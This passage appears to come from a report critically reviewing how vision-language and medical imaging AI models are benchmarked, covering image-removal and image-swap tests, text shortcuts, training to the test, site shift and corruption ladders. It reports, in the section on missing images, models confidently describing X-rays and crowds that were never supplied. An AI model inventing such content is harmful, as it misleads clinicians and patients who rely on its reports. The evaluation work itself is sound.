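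where x is the image, c is the label, τ is a constant and b(x) depends only on the image. The logarithm, called pointwise mutual information, compares how often the image and label occur together with how often they would by chance. If "cup" is 50 times as likely to accompany this image as images in general, the logarithm is 3.9. If it is no more likely than usual, the logarithm is zero.

The formula supports ranking the labels within one image because b(x) is the same for every label. But the threshold compares scores from different images, where b(x) may differ, so the derivation doesn't justify it unless the scores are first put on a common scale. Real matching models also fall short of the ideal, so Lin and colleagues used two of them.

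Most of the ten tested models were 20% to 30% less accurate on the hard set than on unflagged pairs, and GPT-4o was 26% less accurate. Several open models found around 90% of the objects in unflagged pairs but far fewer in the hard set, so their errors there were mainly failures to detect objects that were present. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the hard set by about 10% for Gemini and two InternVL models, because they made fewer false reports, not because they found more of the objects.

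Lin and colleagues call the flagged pairs out-of-distribution, but their procedure may only select pairs that models find hard. If 100 of 1,000 pairs from a single population involved a tiny object, CLIP and BLIP-2 would probably flag those 100. A third model would probably do worse on them too, especially if it used CLIP as its encoder. It might score 60% on the flagged pairs and 90% on the rest, even though all the pairs came from the same population. Leaving every flagged pair out of the comparison set widens the gap further.

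To defend the label, Lin and colleagues built a matching set by applying the same rules to training images, then looked for its image–text pairs in the training data of open models. For 49 of 50 models, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the overlap was at most 5%. This is their best evidence, but it covers only pairs, and the models may still have trained on the same or similar photographs. Some of the photographs come from COCO, which Lin and colleagues mention as common training material for vision-language models. A model could have trained on thousands of photographs of kitchens whose captions never mentioned the cup in the background. For closed models, they infer the shift from the drop in accuracy, but a set of difficult questions would also produce that drop.

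OODBench is therefore better evidence that models miss inconspicuous objects than that they fail on unfamiliar data. A tester could separate the two explanations by matching flagged and unflagged pairs for object size, blur and crowding, then checking whether the performance gap remained. The finding about inconspicuous objects may still be useful to a buyer, since even a routine X-ray can contain a small, inconspicuous fracture at its edge.

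### How quickly the scores age

Every score above is for a specific model version, and developers have since replaced many of these versions. Within the suites, newer models often scored much higher than older ones from the same developer.

| Suite | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| VIA-Bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55.0% | Gemini 3 Pro, 69.2% |
| VIA-Bench, colour illusions only | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28.5% | Gemini 3 Pro, 55.1% |
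| VIA-Bench | GPT-4o, 43.4% | GPT-5 (chat version), 35.2% |
| Percept-V | GPT-4o, 31.7% | GPT-5-mini, 55.2% |
| Percept-V | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18.1% | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, 34.5% |

Guessing would score 28.4% on the colour illusions, so Gemini went from chance to almost twice chance in one generation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also failed every colour plate in the Turing Eye Test. Gao and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve such problems, because scores stayed near zero from 7 billion parameters to 72 billion. The Gemini result makes that look less certain, although multiple-choice questions are easier than open ones. But the chat version of GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o, so a buyer can't assume the newest version is the best at everything.

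A failed test is evidence against the model version tested. The 49.7% score on BabyVision dates from January 2026 and is weak evidence about models released since, so a tester who wants to use the benchmark against a current product has to run it again. A higher score would also need checking, to see whether the new model reads images better or its developer trained it on similar puzzles.

### Training to the test

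Ghosh and colleagues tested the second possibility by generating 60,000 more pictures in the style of Percept-V, 2,000 for each domain, and training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them. Its score rose from 18.1% to 84.3%, well above Gemma's 66.9%. On the larger half of the problems, it rose from 6.4% to 75.3%.

The model learned to do the 30 tasks in Percept-V, and is unlikely to have passed by memorising answers because the programs place shapes at random. Its score there rose by 66 points. But on CV-Bench, which tests basic visual skills with real photographs, its score rose only from 73.9% to 77.6%, and on ColorBench, which tests colour perception, it fell from 46.3% to 46.0%. The gain on Percept-V is therefore a poor measure of how much the model's vision improved in general, although the other scores may also have changed little because those tests partly require different skills.

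Training on BabyVision-style puzzles helped much less. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 1,400 of them, and its score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Its score on tasks that involve following lines and paths fell slightly, from 10.8% to 9.6%. Chen and colleagues had far fewer examples than Ghosh and colleagues and used a different training method, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, developers can use a drawing program that produces unlimited new test items to produce training data as well.

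Gao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their own tasks, and both groups tried training its parts separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

| Part trained | Hidden text | Distorted characters | Colour plates | Percept-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.1 |
| Vision encoder | 86.7 | 94.0 | 87.3 | 75.8 |
| Adapter | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 25.3 |
| Language model | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 82.6 |
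| All three | 90.0 | 95.3 | 77.3 | 84.3 |

These results bear on Gao and colleagues' theory that current designs discard spatial detail before the language model receives it, so no amount of reasoning in words can recover it. Reasoning can't recover detail that is missing from the features, but their proof assumes that the detail is lost in the adapter. In their own experiment, training only the encoder raised accuracy to between 86.7% and 94.0%, so the unchanged adapter could evidently pass on the detail once the encoder had captured it.

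Percept-V points to a different weakness, in the language model. Training only the language model raised the score to 82.6%, so the original encoder must already have supplied most of the information needed, which the language model hadn't learned to use. A low score on a perception test therefore doesn't show which part of the system is at fault, and the same model can do badly on two suites for different reasons.

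The trained model's gains on the Turing Eye Test did not extend to held-out tasks with a different visual style. Testing only on new pictures from the same drawing program would have missed this, because the trained model does well on them. A tester who suspects a vendor of training a model specifically for the test should hold back whole tasks or drawing styles.

### Do basic failures explain clinical ones?

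None of these suites measures diagnosis, and a model can fail at simple visual tasks while scoring well on expert questions. Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, but 49.7% on BabyVision. Either the expert questions need little of what BabyVision measures, or models can answer many of them without reading the image closely. A poor score for following lines is a good reason to test whether a radiology product can follow a feeding tube to its tip on a chest X-ray, but it doesn't show that the product will fail.

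*RadSight* (2026) traces medical models' failures on clinical tasks in radiology to perception by reducing those tasks to simpler questions, such as where an abnormality is, how large it is and what shape it has. Its large benchmark, Perception-Bench, runs from clinical tasks down to these basic questions, and the paper reports substantial deficiencies in several aspects of perception. Because the images are medical, these results bear much more directly on deployment claims than scores for counting circles do.

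The explanation is plausible, since a model that can't tell which lung contains a shadow can hardly base its diagnosis on a correct reading of the X-ray. But errors about location, size or shape don't necessarily cause the wrong diagnoses, because too little radiology in the model's training could cause both. A more direct test would give the model the correct location, size and shape in words and count how many wrong diagnoses it then corrected. If most stayed wrong, the main problem would be knowledge or reasoning.

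The authors also built a model, RadSight, on the assumption that perception should come first. It has separate encoders for flat images and three-dimensional scans, and they assembled 8.37 million training examples for it. Training has four stages: linking images with language, learning fine visual detail, diagnosing, and writing reports. To show that the visual-detail stage improves diagnosis, researchers would have to compare RadSight with a model that had the same encoders and as much radiology data but skipped that stage. Otherwise, the new encoders or the extra medical images could explain the improvement.

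## Controlled experiments that remove or swap the image

A system can answer a medical question correctly without reading the image, because the text reveals the answer or because the question was in its training data. Its benchmark score then overstates how well it perceives images. To check for this, researchers delete the image and ask the question again, which shows how much of the score a system could get from text alone. They may instead swap in an image with a different correct answer, which shows whether the system's answer depends on the image.

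### Six stress tests on medical quizzes

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed and swapped images in tests of six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. (*Nature Medicine* published a later version of this Microsoft Research preprint in June 2026.) Most of their questions came from the picture quizzes of two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each quiz question pairs a short case description with one or more images and a list of possible answers. The table shows GPT-5's results on the tests that remove the image or change the answer list.

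| Questions | Number | Correct with image | Correct without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| NEJM questions that need the image | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| The same 175, options reordered | 175 | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| The same 175, one wrong option replaced by "Unknown" | 175 | 71.7% | 42.9% |
| The same 175, all four wrong options replaced | 175 | 90.9% | 20.0% |

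GPT-5's score on the JAMA questions fell by less than 4 points when the images were removed, so a high score on these questions is weak evidence that a model can read medical images.

The 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image are more revealing. The text may be no more than "What is the diagnosis?", yet GPT-5 answered 66 correctly without the image. Guessing among five options would give about 35, so the gap is too large to be luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did about as well. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which is sensible when the image is missing.

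Gu and colleagues suspect that models remember published questions or have learned which diagnoses tend to be the answer. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with answers from other questions (last row of the table), GPT-5's score without the image fell to chance, even though the correct diagnosis was still on the list. A general preference for common quiz answers would probably have left it some advantage. GPT-5 seems to have needed the original wrong options too, which would make sense if it had memorised the question or learned how quiz writers choose wrong options. With the image, the same change made the questions easier, because a photograph of a rash, for example, rules out a bowel disease.

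The effect of reordering the options is less convincing. GPT-5 answered ten fewer questions correctly without the image but eight more with it. Gu and colleagues think chance may explain the rise, and it may also explain the fall. o4-mini's score without the image didn't change.

In another test, the models were asked to reason step by step on about 100 questions, which lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. Gu and colleagues read the explanations and found correct answers that rested on features the image didn't contain. That audit was qualitative, so it doesn't show how common such explanations are.

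Gu and colleagues also combine five of the tests into a single robustness score, which is hard to interpret. A model loses marks if its accuracy falls when the image is removed, and also if it stays above chance on the 175 questions without the image. A model that refused every question with a missing image would lose marks for the drop in accuracy, even though a hospital would want it to refuse.

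### What 40 swapped images can show

In the remaining test, Gu and colleagues chose 40 NEJM questions whose answers were closely tied to visual features. They replaced each image with one that matched an originally wrong option, making that option the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 36.7% to 41.7%.

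The test has 40 questions, but a score of 83.3% isn't possible with 40 answers. All the reported percentages fit 120 answers, which may mean three for each question. Repeated answers to one question aren't independent, so it is safer to treat the sample as 40. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's score of 51.7% is then about 36% to 67%, and the interval for its 32-point drop is about 12 to 51 points. Forty questions are enough to show that GPT-5 did worse on the swapped images, but too few to rank the models, for instance to say that o3, which lost 24 points, handles the swaps better than o4-mini, which lost 34.

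Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers, but the result also shows that GPT-5 often used the new image. GPT-5 answered 83.3% of the questions correctly with the original images and 51.7% after the swap. Each swap made a different option correct, so GPT-5 would have scored at most 16.7% by repeating its original answers. At least 35% of its answers must therefore have changed to the new correct option.

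Some of the remaining errors may be ordinary misreadings. The replacement images came from a Google image search, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that these images may have been harder to read. In one example, the researchers replaced an image of a Chiari malformation, a defect at the base of the skull, with one of a brain aneurysm. All five models answered "Paget disease", which was neither the old answer nor the new one, so they had evidently responded to the new image but misread it.

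### Confident descriptions of missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when a question refers to an image that nobody supplied. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 such questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. Every current model they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave a confident answer more than 60% of the time on average across the categories. When they added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models gave a confident answer 90% to 100% of the time.

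When asked about images that had not been provided, Gemini 3 Pro said there were 98 people in a crowd, and GPT-5 wrote a chest X-ray report that found no acute abnormality. The rates of such answers may be slightly too high, because GPT-5 also graded the answers and checked only whether they expressed doubt or mentioned the missing image. A confident reply therefore counted even if it described nothing in particular.

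In a hospital, an image upload can fail without anyone noticing, and the system might then write a fluent report without having received an image. Asadi and colleagues found that models behaved better in their consumer apps than through their APIs. The advantage disappeared when the prompt included the words "Number of attachments: 1", which a hospital's software might add.

Asadi and colleagues also compared each model's accuracy with and without images. Without images, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks. The share ranged from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks, with medical benchmarks towards the top of that range.

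This ratio overstates how much the text contributes because it includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, a ratio of 71%. Guessing would score 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 57%. GPT-5.1 therefore kept more than half of its advantage over guessing when the images were removed.

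They also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out ReXVQA questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that a model can do very well on ReXVQA by learning patterns in its wording, so beating radiologists on it is poor evidence that a system can read X-rays. The comparison doesn't measure medical skill, because the radiologists hadn't studied 100,000 questions by the same question writers.

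### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for removing questions that models can answer without the image.

1. Ask each model in the comparison every question without its image.
2. Delete every question that at least one model answers correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any training questions that come with the benchmark, then delete whatever else it answers correctly.
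4. Test all the models on the remaining questions, with images.

In the first step, the prompt doesn't mention that the image is missing. GPT-5.1 scored lower on most kinds of question when it was told the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Benchmark designers who use the guessing prompt may therefore overlook questions that a model can answer from the text alone.

Asadi and colleagues ran the procedure, without the optional step, on three benchmarks and three models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It deleted 74% to 77% of the questions. MicroVQA shrank from 1,042 questions to 240, and scores on it fell from 61.5% to 15.4% for GPT-5.1 and from 68.8% to 23.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

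These scores are close to chance, but they don't show that the models can't read microscope images. B-Clean deletes many questions because of lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and B-Clean would delete those questions.

B-Clean also deletes questions on which the image helped. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images, and only about 37 of those remained after cleaning, so B-Clean deleted about 604. GPT-5.1 answered only 456 questions correctly without images, so it got at least 148 of the deleted questions right with the image and wrong without it. B-Clean removed these because another model had answered them correctly without the image. Questions with a wrong answer key are more likely to remain, because good models tend to be marked wrong on them with or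 without an image.

Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with those of models that weren't part of the cleaning, because adding a fourth model would change the test. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but the models that swapped ranks scored within about 2 points of each other, a difference of five to ten questions.

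### Training on the test set

B-Clean finds questions that existing models already answer without the image. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, look for questions that a model could *learn* to answer from patterns in the benchmark's text. They propose that designers run this check before releasing a benchmark.

1. Remove the images and divide the questions at random into five groups.
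2. Train a text-only model on the questions and correct answers in four of the groups.
3. Test it on the fifth group and record a score for each question. For multiple choice, this is the probability the model gave to the correct option.
4. Repeat until each group has served once as the test group.

Every question then has a score from a model that was not trained on it. Brown and colleagues compare the average of these scores with the same model's score before training, to separate the effect of training on the benchmark from the model's prior ability.

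Qwen2-7B improved from 24.7% to 42.7% on VSI-Bench, which asks about distances, sizes and counts in videos of rooms, and from 47.3% to 60.3% on CV-Bench. The answers can follow very simple patterns. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". When CV-Bench asks whether books or another object is closer, the answer is the books in 60 of 64 cases.

Training barely changed the score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, although GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image. Brown and colleagues infer that GPT-4o relied mostly on general knowledge for these questions. Rewording the questions or balancing the answers would do little to prevent this.

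Designers can use the question scores to prune a benchmark. They remove a batch of the highest-scoring questions, train and score again, and repeat this until they have removed a set number or no remaining score exceeds a threshold. They have to score again after each batch because removing questions can create new patterns in those that remain.

The paper's best test of pruning used filters that Brown and colleagues wrote by hand for VSI-Bench. These filters removed 54% of the questions. A model trained on similar questions had scored 57.1% with the videos and 44.7% without them. On the pruned version, it scored 48.7% and 32.0%, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same share of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average. The automatic procedure, when it removed as many questions, widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

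Pruning also changes what a benchmark measures. The hand-written filters removed 86% of one type of question about direction but only 2% of another. A small gain from training doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of text shortcuts, since a stronger model might find shortcuts that a weaker one missed.

Neither this check nor B-Clean can detect a shortcut within the image. Software that recognises chest drains instead of collapsed lungs would pass both, because it still needs the image.

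### Do systems ignore the images they receive?

None of the deletion experiments shows that a system ignores an image when it has one. A system that can guess an answer from the options alone might still use the image when it is provided. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images, and GPT-5 scored 29 points higher with the images on the 175 questions that needed them.

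Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested whether eight open-weight systems use the image. They asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a finding was present, and then swapped in another patient's X-ray. One kind of swap kept the correct answer the same, and the other reversed it. A perfect reader would never change its answer after the first kind and always change it after the second. The table shows how often five multimodal models changed answers that had been correct.

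| Model | Changed when the correct answer stayed the same | Changed when the correct answer was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen clearly used the X-rays, since they changed their answers about twice as often when they should have as when they shouldn't have. Mistral changed its answers almost as often when it shouldn't have as when it should have. LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered "yes" to every question.

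Accuracy didn't reliably distinguish these kinds of behaviour. In one block of 452 questions, every finding was present, so LLaVA-Med's habit of saying that findings were present would earn a perfect score. A text-only model scored 91.8% on that block, higher than Gemma. On questions that depended on the X-ray, Gemma's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 10.4 points higher than the text-only model's.

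The image swaps show that Qwen used the X-rays. A test that only removed the images would have been misleading, because Qwen repeated 64% of its correct answers without an X-ray, which might suggest that it hardly used them.

When the X-ray was replaced with one that made the opposite answer correct, the three models that used the images still repeated about half of the answers they had originally gotten right. Ignoring the image may not explain all of these errors. The same models had balanced accuracies of only 57% to 63% on the questions that depended on the X-ray, so they would also have misread many of the replacements.

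Lotfinia and colleagues also checked whether the models used the right part of the X-ray. When they blacked out the area a radiologist had marked as showing the finding, Gemma changed 29.8% of its correct answers. When they blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror-image position, it changed 9.6%. Some of its answers therefore depended on the marked area, but most stayed the same without it. Those answers weren't necessarily guesses, because a finding can extend beyond the marked area.

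Developers often present heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a model weighted most, as evidence that the model relied on the right part of the image. Researchers at IIIT Hyderabad in India compared four models' heat maps with radiologists' markings on chest X-rays. According to a Russian news report on their audit, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heat maps"), the models did no better on typical cases than simple templates of where each abnormality usually appears. Two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma-4B, showed localisation tied to the individual image, but only on atypical cases.

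A model can highlight an enlarged heart without having examined the X-ray, because the heart is in nearly the same place in everyone. A tester who wants to know whether a model finds abnormalities should include enough cases in unusual places and report them separately. Even a well-placed heat map is weaker evidence than Lotfinia and colleagues' test of blacking out areas, because it doesn't show that the answer would change if the highlighted area did.

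### Misleading text alongside the image

In a hospital, an X-ray usually comes with text, such as the reason for the examination or an earlier report. This text is useful to a model when it is correct. A 2026 paper by Buckley and colleagues in *Nature Communications* examined how such text affects multimodal models. According to Lotfinia and colleagues' summary, the models became more accurate on clinical image challenges as the case contained more informative text.

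In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) tested what happens when the material accompanying an X-ray is wrong. A radiologist selected 240 chest X-rays and, for each, a plausible but incorrect finding. Ten models chose from 12 labels, first with the X-ray alone and then with accurate or misleading material added. The table covers only cases that a model had answered correctly from the X-ray alone, and averages the results over the ten models.

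| Added material | Became wrong with accurate material | Became wrong with misleading material | Share of the latter that matched the misleading finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Reason for the X-ray | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow on the X-ray | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

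The models often changed correct answers even when nothing misled them, so the column for accurate material is a necessary comparison. An arrow pointing to the right place made the models abandon 42% of their correct answers, so the errors that follow a misplaced arrow cannot all be attributed to its position. Misleading notes had a much clearer effect. They raised the rate from 13% to 78%, and most of the new errors repeated the note's finding.

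The models were poor at the basic task, which limits what we can conclude from these figures. With the X-ray alone, they chose the right label in 8.3% to 35.8% of cases, and random guessing would score 8.3%, so some of the correct answers they later abandoned were lucky guesses. If notes are usually right, a model that reads X-rays this badly might reasonably follow them. GPT-5.5 scored 30.4% with the X-ray alone, 70.8% with an accurate note and 10.8% with a misleading one. The models also couldn't decline to pick a label. In a small trial, GPT-5.5 switched less often when the prompt dealt with possible conflicts between text and image, so a vendor may be able to reduce the problem.

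### Whether the results apply to newer models

Most of the closed models in these experiments date from 2025. *MC-CXR* tested newer ones (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and all three followed misleading notes. But it did not test whether GPT-5.5 would still describe an X-ray that was never supplied, or how it would perform on Gu and colleagues' swapped images.

Newer models aren't always better at handling missing images. GPT-4o usually refused to answer the 175 questions without the image, while GPT-5 answered and was often right. Asadi and colleagues also found that the latest version of a model could describe missing images more often than earlier versions did.

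The findings about benchmarks should stay valid longer than the findings about models. If GPT-5 could answer 83% of the JAMA questions from their text alone, a later model probably can too, so a vendor that cites its new product's JAMA score has shown little about how well the product interprets images. A hospital with a few hundred labelled X-rays could test whether the product uses them by swapping them between patients, as Lotfinia and colleagues did.

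## Medical images from other hospitals, scanners and conditions

When a hospital installs software developed elsewhere, its images differ from those used to develop the software because the scanners, staff and patients are different. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. They found that a pneumonia detector had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, which can help it predict pneumonia if the disease is more common at one hospital than another.

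Recognizing which hospital an image came from can raise software's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the measure that most studies of this kind report. The software gives each image a score, and the AUC is the chance that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a test combines 1,000 X-rays from a hospital where 300 of the patients have pneumonia with 1,000 from a hospital where 10 do. Software that can only tell the hospitals apart, and gives every image from the first one high score and every image from the second one lower score, has an AUC of 0.78 on the combined test but 0.5 within either hospital.

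DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reported a similar problem in software for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Developers had often taken images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the diagnosis.

### How much accuracy falls at a new site

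Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for recent studies that tested diagnostic software for CT or MRI scans both on data from its original setting and on outside data. Only six of the 342 records they found qualified. The median fall in AUC on outside data was about 0.03. Four of the studies reported sensitivity and specificity, and the largest fall in specificity was 24 percentage points.

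| Scan and task | Sensitivity, original data | Sensitivity, outside data | Specificity, original data | Specificity, outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT, COVID-19 or influenza | 87.9% | 83.4% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Prostate MRI, cancer | 96% | 95% | 68% | 67% |
| MRI of the nasopharynx | 79.5% | 74.3% | 91% | 92.8% |
| Neck CT, fractures | 85% | 86% | 94% | 70% |

Suleman and colleagues write that sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external validations, but their table shows this in only two of these four studies. The 24-point loss in specificity isn't typical, since specificity rose slightly in two of the four. That loss comes from a study of 50 older patients with a neck fracture and 50 without. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval for the 70% specificity runs from about 56% to 81%.

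Even so, a loss of that size would matter a great deal in practice. If 40 of 1,000 patients have a fracture, the software finds about 34 of them at either site, but its false alarms rise from 58 to 288. The AUC can stay the same despite such a change because it depends only on the order of the scores. If ageing bones raise every patient's score by the same amount, the order doesn't change, but many more healthy patients cross the alarm threshold. Anyone checking a claim about sensitivity and specificity therefore has to test the software at the threshold it will use. A hospital may be able to fix the problem by using its own cases to choose a new threshold, but it then needs different cases to check the result.

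Six studies are too few to show how often software loses accuracy. Suleman and colleagues cite an earlier review of 86 algorithms, of which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC.

Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, found a loss of that size. Their software, IAIA-BL, takes the section of a mammogram around a lump, classifies the lump's edge as smooth, indistinct or spiky, and uses that result to predict whether the lump is cancer. They tested it and two comparison models on images from Duke University, where the training data came from, and on outside images from Emory University and the software company iCAD. The AUC for predicting cancer averaged 0.12 lower on the outside images. The samples were small (the Duke test set had 78 images) and the confidence intervals overlapped,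 so the true loss could be much smaller. The decline was clearer for classifying edges, where IAIA-BL's AUC fell from 0.95 at Duke to 0.63 at Emory and 0.70 on iCAD's images.

IAIA-BL also maps the parts of the image that determined its answer. At every site, at least 92% of the highlighted area lay within the marked region around the lump. The software was still misclassifying the lump's edge, so a heat map that highlights the right area at a new hospital doesn't show that the answers are right.

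### When the correct answers change too

A new hospital may also label its images differently. At Duke, a single radiologist labelled the edges of the lumps in the training images, while Emory and iCAD supplied their own labels. Some of IAIA-BL's apparent errors may therefore be disagreements between radiologists. Such disagreements are less likely to explain the lower AUC for cancer, because those diagnoses came from biopsies.

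*Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* reports that four classifiers did well on a public collection from a hospital in Guangzhou but worse on images from one in Hainan. The average F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive answers that are right, fell by up to 0.19. For viral pneumonia, one classifier's score fell by 0.32. But the Hainan hospital based its diagnoses on tests for the pathogen as well as on X-rays and symptoms, so here too the lower scores could come from the new images, the different standard of diagnosis, or both.

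Labels can also make software look better on outside data. In *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology*, the AUC was 5–11% higher on an outside test set. The researchers attribute this to a larger share of images on which human readers agreed. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the change in hospital, a tester could have the same panel of radiologists relabel a sample from each hospital and compare the software's scores on the new labels.

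### Vision-language models on teaching cases and routine cases

Many medical benchmarks use published teaching cases, and vision-language models' performance on these can also fail to transfer to routine cases. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ten models on 360 English teaching cases from Eurorad, a public collection, and 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital's private archive. Each model received the patient's history, with or without images that a radiologist had selected, and listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood.

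Two radiologists, who didn't know which model had written the answers, gave each diagnosis up to 3 points for completeness. The researchers multiplied the points by 1 for a diagnosis in first place, 0.8 for second place and so on down to 0.2, and kept the highest result. A complete diagnosis in second place therefore scored 2.4. The table shows the average scores of the four closed models.

| Model | Teaching cases, history only | Teaching cases, with images | Routine cases, history only | Routine cases, with images |
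|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.48 | 1.14 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

Given only the patient history, all four models did better on the routine cases. o3 scored lower overall on those cases because the images helped it less, adding 0.20 points compared with 0.66 on the teaching cases. One likely reason is that the routine cases had fewer images, with a median of two compared with six. The teaching cases also included many more rare diseases, but this explains little of the drop, because o3's score on common diseases alone fell from 1.04 on teaching cases to 0.76 on routine ones. The models may also have seen the Eurorad teaching cases in training. If they had memorised the text, they would probably have scored higher on those cases from the histories alone,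 but familiar images could still have helped.

Two large Chinese open models did better on the routine cases. InternVL3-78B rose from 0.48 to 0.75, and o3's lead over it shrank from 0.66 points to 0.04. To test whether Chinese text had lowered o3's score, the researchers translated the histories into English and ran all ten models again. Every model scored lower, including o3, so the Chinese text probably wasn't the cause, although the machine translation may have lost clinical detail.

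When the researchers supplied whole CT and MRI scans as video at ten frames per second, all eight models that could process them scored 5% to 31% lower than with the images the radiologist had selected. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.54, no better than it did without images. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle whole scans better. But a vendor that tests its product on selected images should say in its claim that a radiologist has to select them.

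### Testing across 35 kinds of image

*MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a much wider range of material, drawn from 410 public datasets covering 35 kinds of biomedical image, including CT scans, stained tissue and electron microscopy. Models had to classify a whole image, classify a marked region or locate a named object, in both multiple-choice and open form. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average accuracy across the eight versions of these tasks, at 45.3%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 42.5%. The previous Opus model scored 36.1%.

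Opus 5.5 classified 58.0% of whole images correctly when it could choose from a list of answers, but only 32.2% when it had to supply the answer itself. Radiologists don't usually provide a list containing the right answer when they ask what an X-ray shows.

MMBU appears to depend on its images more than the journal quizzes that GPT-5 could mostly answer from text. On the multiple-choice questions, five open models averaged 0.35 with the images and 0.18 without them, the same as random guessing.

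Results on MMBU also cast doubt on some gains from medical training. The two Lingshu models, adapted for medicine from general models, outscored those general models on three older medical benchmarks but did worse than them on the matching parts of MMBU. One possible reason is that developers often train medical models on the older benchmarks' training data. OctoMed, another adapted model, outscored its general model on both sets of tests.

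A hospital can't use the 45.3% as an error rate, because the average weights eight tasks equally and no clinic performs them in equal numbers. D'Cunha and colleagues also left out datasets with blurry images or processing faults, so the scores measure performance on varied images but not on poor-quality ones.

### How to build a corruption ladder

Researchers often test how well a model performs on bad scans by degrading good ones in measured steps, as Hendrycks and Dietterich did with ordinary photographs. The resulting series of images is sometimes called a corruption ladder.

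1. Write a program that adds a fault, such as motion blur, at an adjustable strength.
2. Choose several strengths, from mild to severe.
3. Apply each strength to every clean test image, keeping the original label.
4. Record the error rate at each strength, starting with the clean images.

Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, built ladders with five strengths for seven faults: two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, and changes in brightness, contrast and pixel size. They applied them to blood cells, mammograms, chest X-rays and two kinds of eye image, which made 7 × 5 × 5 = 175 test sets. For each fault c, they summed a model's error rates E over the five strengths s and divided by the same sum for CLIP, the general image–text model:

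corruption error for c = Σₛ E(model, s, c) / Σₛ E(CLIP, s, c).

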